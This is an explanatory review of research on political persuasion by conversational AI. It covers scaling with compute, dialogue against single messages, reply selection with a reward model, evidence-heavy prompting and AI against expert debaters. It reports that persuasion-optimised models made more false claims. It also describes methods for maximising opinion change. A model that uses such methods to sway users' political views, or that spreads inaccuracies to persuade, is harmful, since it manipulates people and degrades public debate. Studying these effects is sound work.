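The single-message study left open what dialogue, personalisation, better prompting and training for persuasion would add. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested all four. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Science* that December.

### The design and the results on scale

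The team ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 sets of answers from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. They had to stay for at least two turns and could continue for up to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments used 19 models and 707 positions.

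Hackenburg and colleagues kept the most useful feature of the earlier design by giving every open model the same post-training, this time on 100,000 general conversations from a public collection called UltraChat. The largest open model, Llama-3.1-405B, had more than five times as many parameters as any open model in the single-message study. They also asked for people's opinions beforehand, which removed much of the noise from different starting points, and measured scale by training compute instead of parameters.

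Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points to the persuasive effect among models with shared tuning (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25) and 1.59 points across all 17 models in the scale analysis (1.07 to 2.13). Among models that kept their developers' own post-training, the estimated increase was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is not reliably different from zero.

Differences in post-training could easily hide an effect of scale in that last group. The team tested two versions of one model, Qwen1.5-72B. It moved opinion by 6.3 points with the shared tuning and by 8.7 with its developer's own chat tuning, a gap about three times its standard error. In the pilot for the single-message study, 10,000 public examples had seemed to match a developer's tuning of a 7B model, but even 100,000 did not match it for this 72B model in conversation.

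To check whether persuasiveness levelled off, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a straight line or a flexible curve better predicted results for models left out of the fit. The line did slightly better across all models. The curve did better among the models with shared tuning, but by less than two standard errors, so the team used the line there too.

The individual estimates in that group suggest that the persuasive effect may flatten as compute increases. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, compute rose 23-fold and the effect rose from 1.2 to 5.4 points. From Qwen1.5-7B to Llama-3.1-405B, compute rose about 217-fold, but the effect rose only to 8.7 points. This evidence is weak, much like the evidence for the S-shaped curve in the single-message study, because the group has so few models and the second comparison is between different model families.

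### Comparing the two slopes

The single-message study had a slope of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The slope of 1.83 is per tenfold increase in training compute, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. Making a model ten times larger raises compute tenfold if the amount of text stays the same, and a hundredfold if the text grows in proportion. A slope of 1.83 per tenfold compute therefore corresponds to between 1.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with fixed data, and about 3.7, with data growing in proportion. The earlier 2.9 falls inside that range, so 1.83 is not necessarily a smaller return to scale.

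The first conversation experiment included ten open models tuned the same way. A straight line fitted to their published persuasive effects against the logarithm of parameter count rises by about 2.8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, almost the same as the earlier slope. The comparison is rough because it ignores differences in precision between the estimates and mixes Qwen models with Llama models. The Llama models had roughly four to six times as much training text, so the larger ones probably make the line steeper than parameters alone would.

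Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". Comparing the two slopes doesn't establish this. A proper test would have small and large models each write messages and hold conversations, on the same issues and with similar participants. The team tested both formats with only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Conversation's advantage over static messages was 0.66 points larger for GPT-4.5, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points, and the two results came from separate experiments with different issues.

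No newer study appears to have compared model sizes using single messages and human readers. Two papers from 2025 used a language model as the audience. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, larger models were more persuasive to a small Llama model, both in a single round and over three rounds. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, by contrast, going from 1.8 billion to 14 billion parameters within the Qwen-1.5 chat family made models only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less.

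These results are a poor guide to how people react, which Anthropic had already found hard to predict with model judges. In the conversation study, human participants moved 1.7 points after talking to the 1.8B Qwen model and 4.9 points after talking to the 14B one. The tuning and the task were different, but the larger model moved people nearly three times as far.

### Conversation against a single message

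Two groups read a 200-word message instead of chatting, which allowed a direct comparison of the two formats. Conversation moved opinion by 2.94 points more than the message for GPT-4o, and by 3.60 points more for GPT-4.5.

For GPT-4.5, the effect of conversation was 52% larger than that of a single message. For GPT-4o, the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gave 41%, which doesn't fit the message effect of 6.1 points in the accepted manuscript of the journal paper. The supplement lists that effect as 6.05 points, so the percentage is probably wrong and should be about 49%.

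Most of the conversation's immediate advantage had disappeared a month later. When the team contacted participants again, GPT-4o's conversation still had an effect of 3.17 points and its message an effect of 3.00. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasised that 36% of the conversation's effect remained, but by the same calculation, about half of the message's effect did too. The later estimates are less precise, so a modest lasting advantage is possible.

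Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation even at the start. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view, if they had one. It did so in one of four ways:

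- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's background
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind

Most of these approaches moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct conversation. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

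Even with only about 300 people per condition in each experiment, an advantage of 3 points should have shown up. Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could detect differences above roughly 1.5 to 2 points.

The short length of the conversations is a better explanation. Argyle and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes at most with the AI, and the researchers warned that longer conversations might work differently. They also found that the core arguments were much the same in all four conditions. If conversation persuades mainly by giving people more information, a short exchange that repeats the arguments of a good message shouldn't add much. The weak results of the motivational interview, in which GPT-4 offered no new information, fit this account. An experiment that held the amount of text equal across formats would be a better test.

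Pooling earlier studies does little to resolve the disagreement. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Model and format made no significant difference when tested separately, but both did in a regression that combined them with topic. In that regression, AI did better against humans in conversation than in single messages, and GPT-4 models did better than Claude 3 models.

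Hölbling and colleagues warned that this regression might be overfitted, meaning it had so many terms for so few data points that it could be fitting noise. They had good reason to, because every Claude estimate came from a conversation and every GPT-3 estimate from a single message, which makes the effect of the model hard to separate from the effect of the format. The regression also estimated that the older GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4. And because the estimates measure AI's lead over humans within each format, they can't show which format is more persuasive.

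### Other ways to make a model more persuasive

Several changes in the conversation study made as much difference as a large increase in scale, or more:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the training compute, all models | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
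| Choosing replies with a reward model, developer-tuned models | 0.63 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of using a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o had about the same estimated training compute, so Hackenburg and colleagues attributed the gap between them to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI's methods are not public, so it is impossible to say what in the newer version was responsible.

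The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B from 5.9 to 9.0 points. The 405B version of Llama, which is about 50 times as large, had an effect of 7.6 points without the reward model. Training the models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations had no significant effect on their persuasiveness.

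The estimated ceiling of about 12 points for single messages applied to models without such training. In conversation, the researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points on average. That figure can't be compared directly with the ceiling, because the format, country and issues were all different, but it shows how much more persuasive a conversation could be than the average one, which moved opinion by 9.4 points.

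Personalisation helped reliably, but by no more than 1 point with any method. The methods included adding a participant's stated reasons to the prompt and training on nine pieces of demographic and political information. A gain this small would be easy to miss in a smaller experiment, so the result is compatible with the 2024 microtargeting study, which detected no benefit.

### Information density

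The team randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to draw out the person's views before arguing, or to appeal to their moral values, worked less well than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they called information density. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, though its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness.

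These figures do not prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomised the strategies, but asking a model for evidence also changes its tone, the length of its replies and its choice of arguments. Simonsohn's objection to the task completion analysis, that a supposed mediator can be credited with the effects of other things, applies here too.

The models were also less accurate when they gave more information. When the team asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims were probably a by-product rather than what made it persuasive. In a separate test, telling Llama-3.1-405B to make things up lowered its accuracy slightly and did not make it more persuasive.

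The advice to use facts may not suit every model. Chen and colleagues found that an information prompt made Claude Sonnet 4 more persuasive but gave no overall advantage across the models they tested.

### When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as people

The best evidence on the role of information comes from an experiment that restricted how much a model could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had leading models compete with skilled human persuaders in conversations on British policy issues. The humans included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

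The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

In the same experiment, the team limited the models' replies in some conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This cut the models' average reply from 294 words to 55 and increased the time per reply from less than a second to about a minute and a half. Their advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

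Participants' ratings changed as one would expect if information were responsible. Ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much.

This result may help explain the findings of the single-message study, which had a 200-word limit. Over a typical conversation, an unrestricted model wrote roughly 1,900 words and a restricted one about 350. If leading models outdo skilled people mainly by supplying more information, they would probably not be much more persuasive in 200 words. Consistent with this, none of the 24 models in the earlier study was significantly more persuasive than the human texts. The result also makes it more plausible that the limit hid differences between large and small models.

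The experiment can't confirm that last point because it included no small models. Hackenburg and colleagues also restricted length and speed together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Of the two, only length is relevant to a written message, because readers don't have to wait for it.

The effects again faded. In September 2026, the team re-surveyed 2,782 people, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

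### Getting people to have the conversation

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in research for pay. In the 2025 conversation study, they could leave after two turns without losing money. Most stayed longer, so they evidently found the task tolerable, but they had already set aside the time. Hackenburg and colleagues said it was unclear whether people would sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey. In the expert study, where conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, they described such conditions as "demanding to reproduce" elsewhere.

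A single message requires much less of recipients, who only have to read it. Based on GPT-4o's immediate results, two completed conversations would produce about the same total change in opinion as three people reading the message. Based on the results a month later, a campaign would need nearly as many completed conversations as readers to produce the same change.
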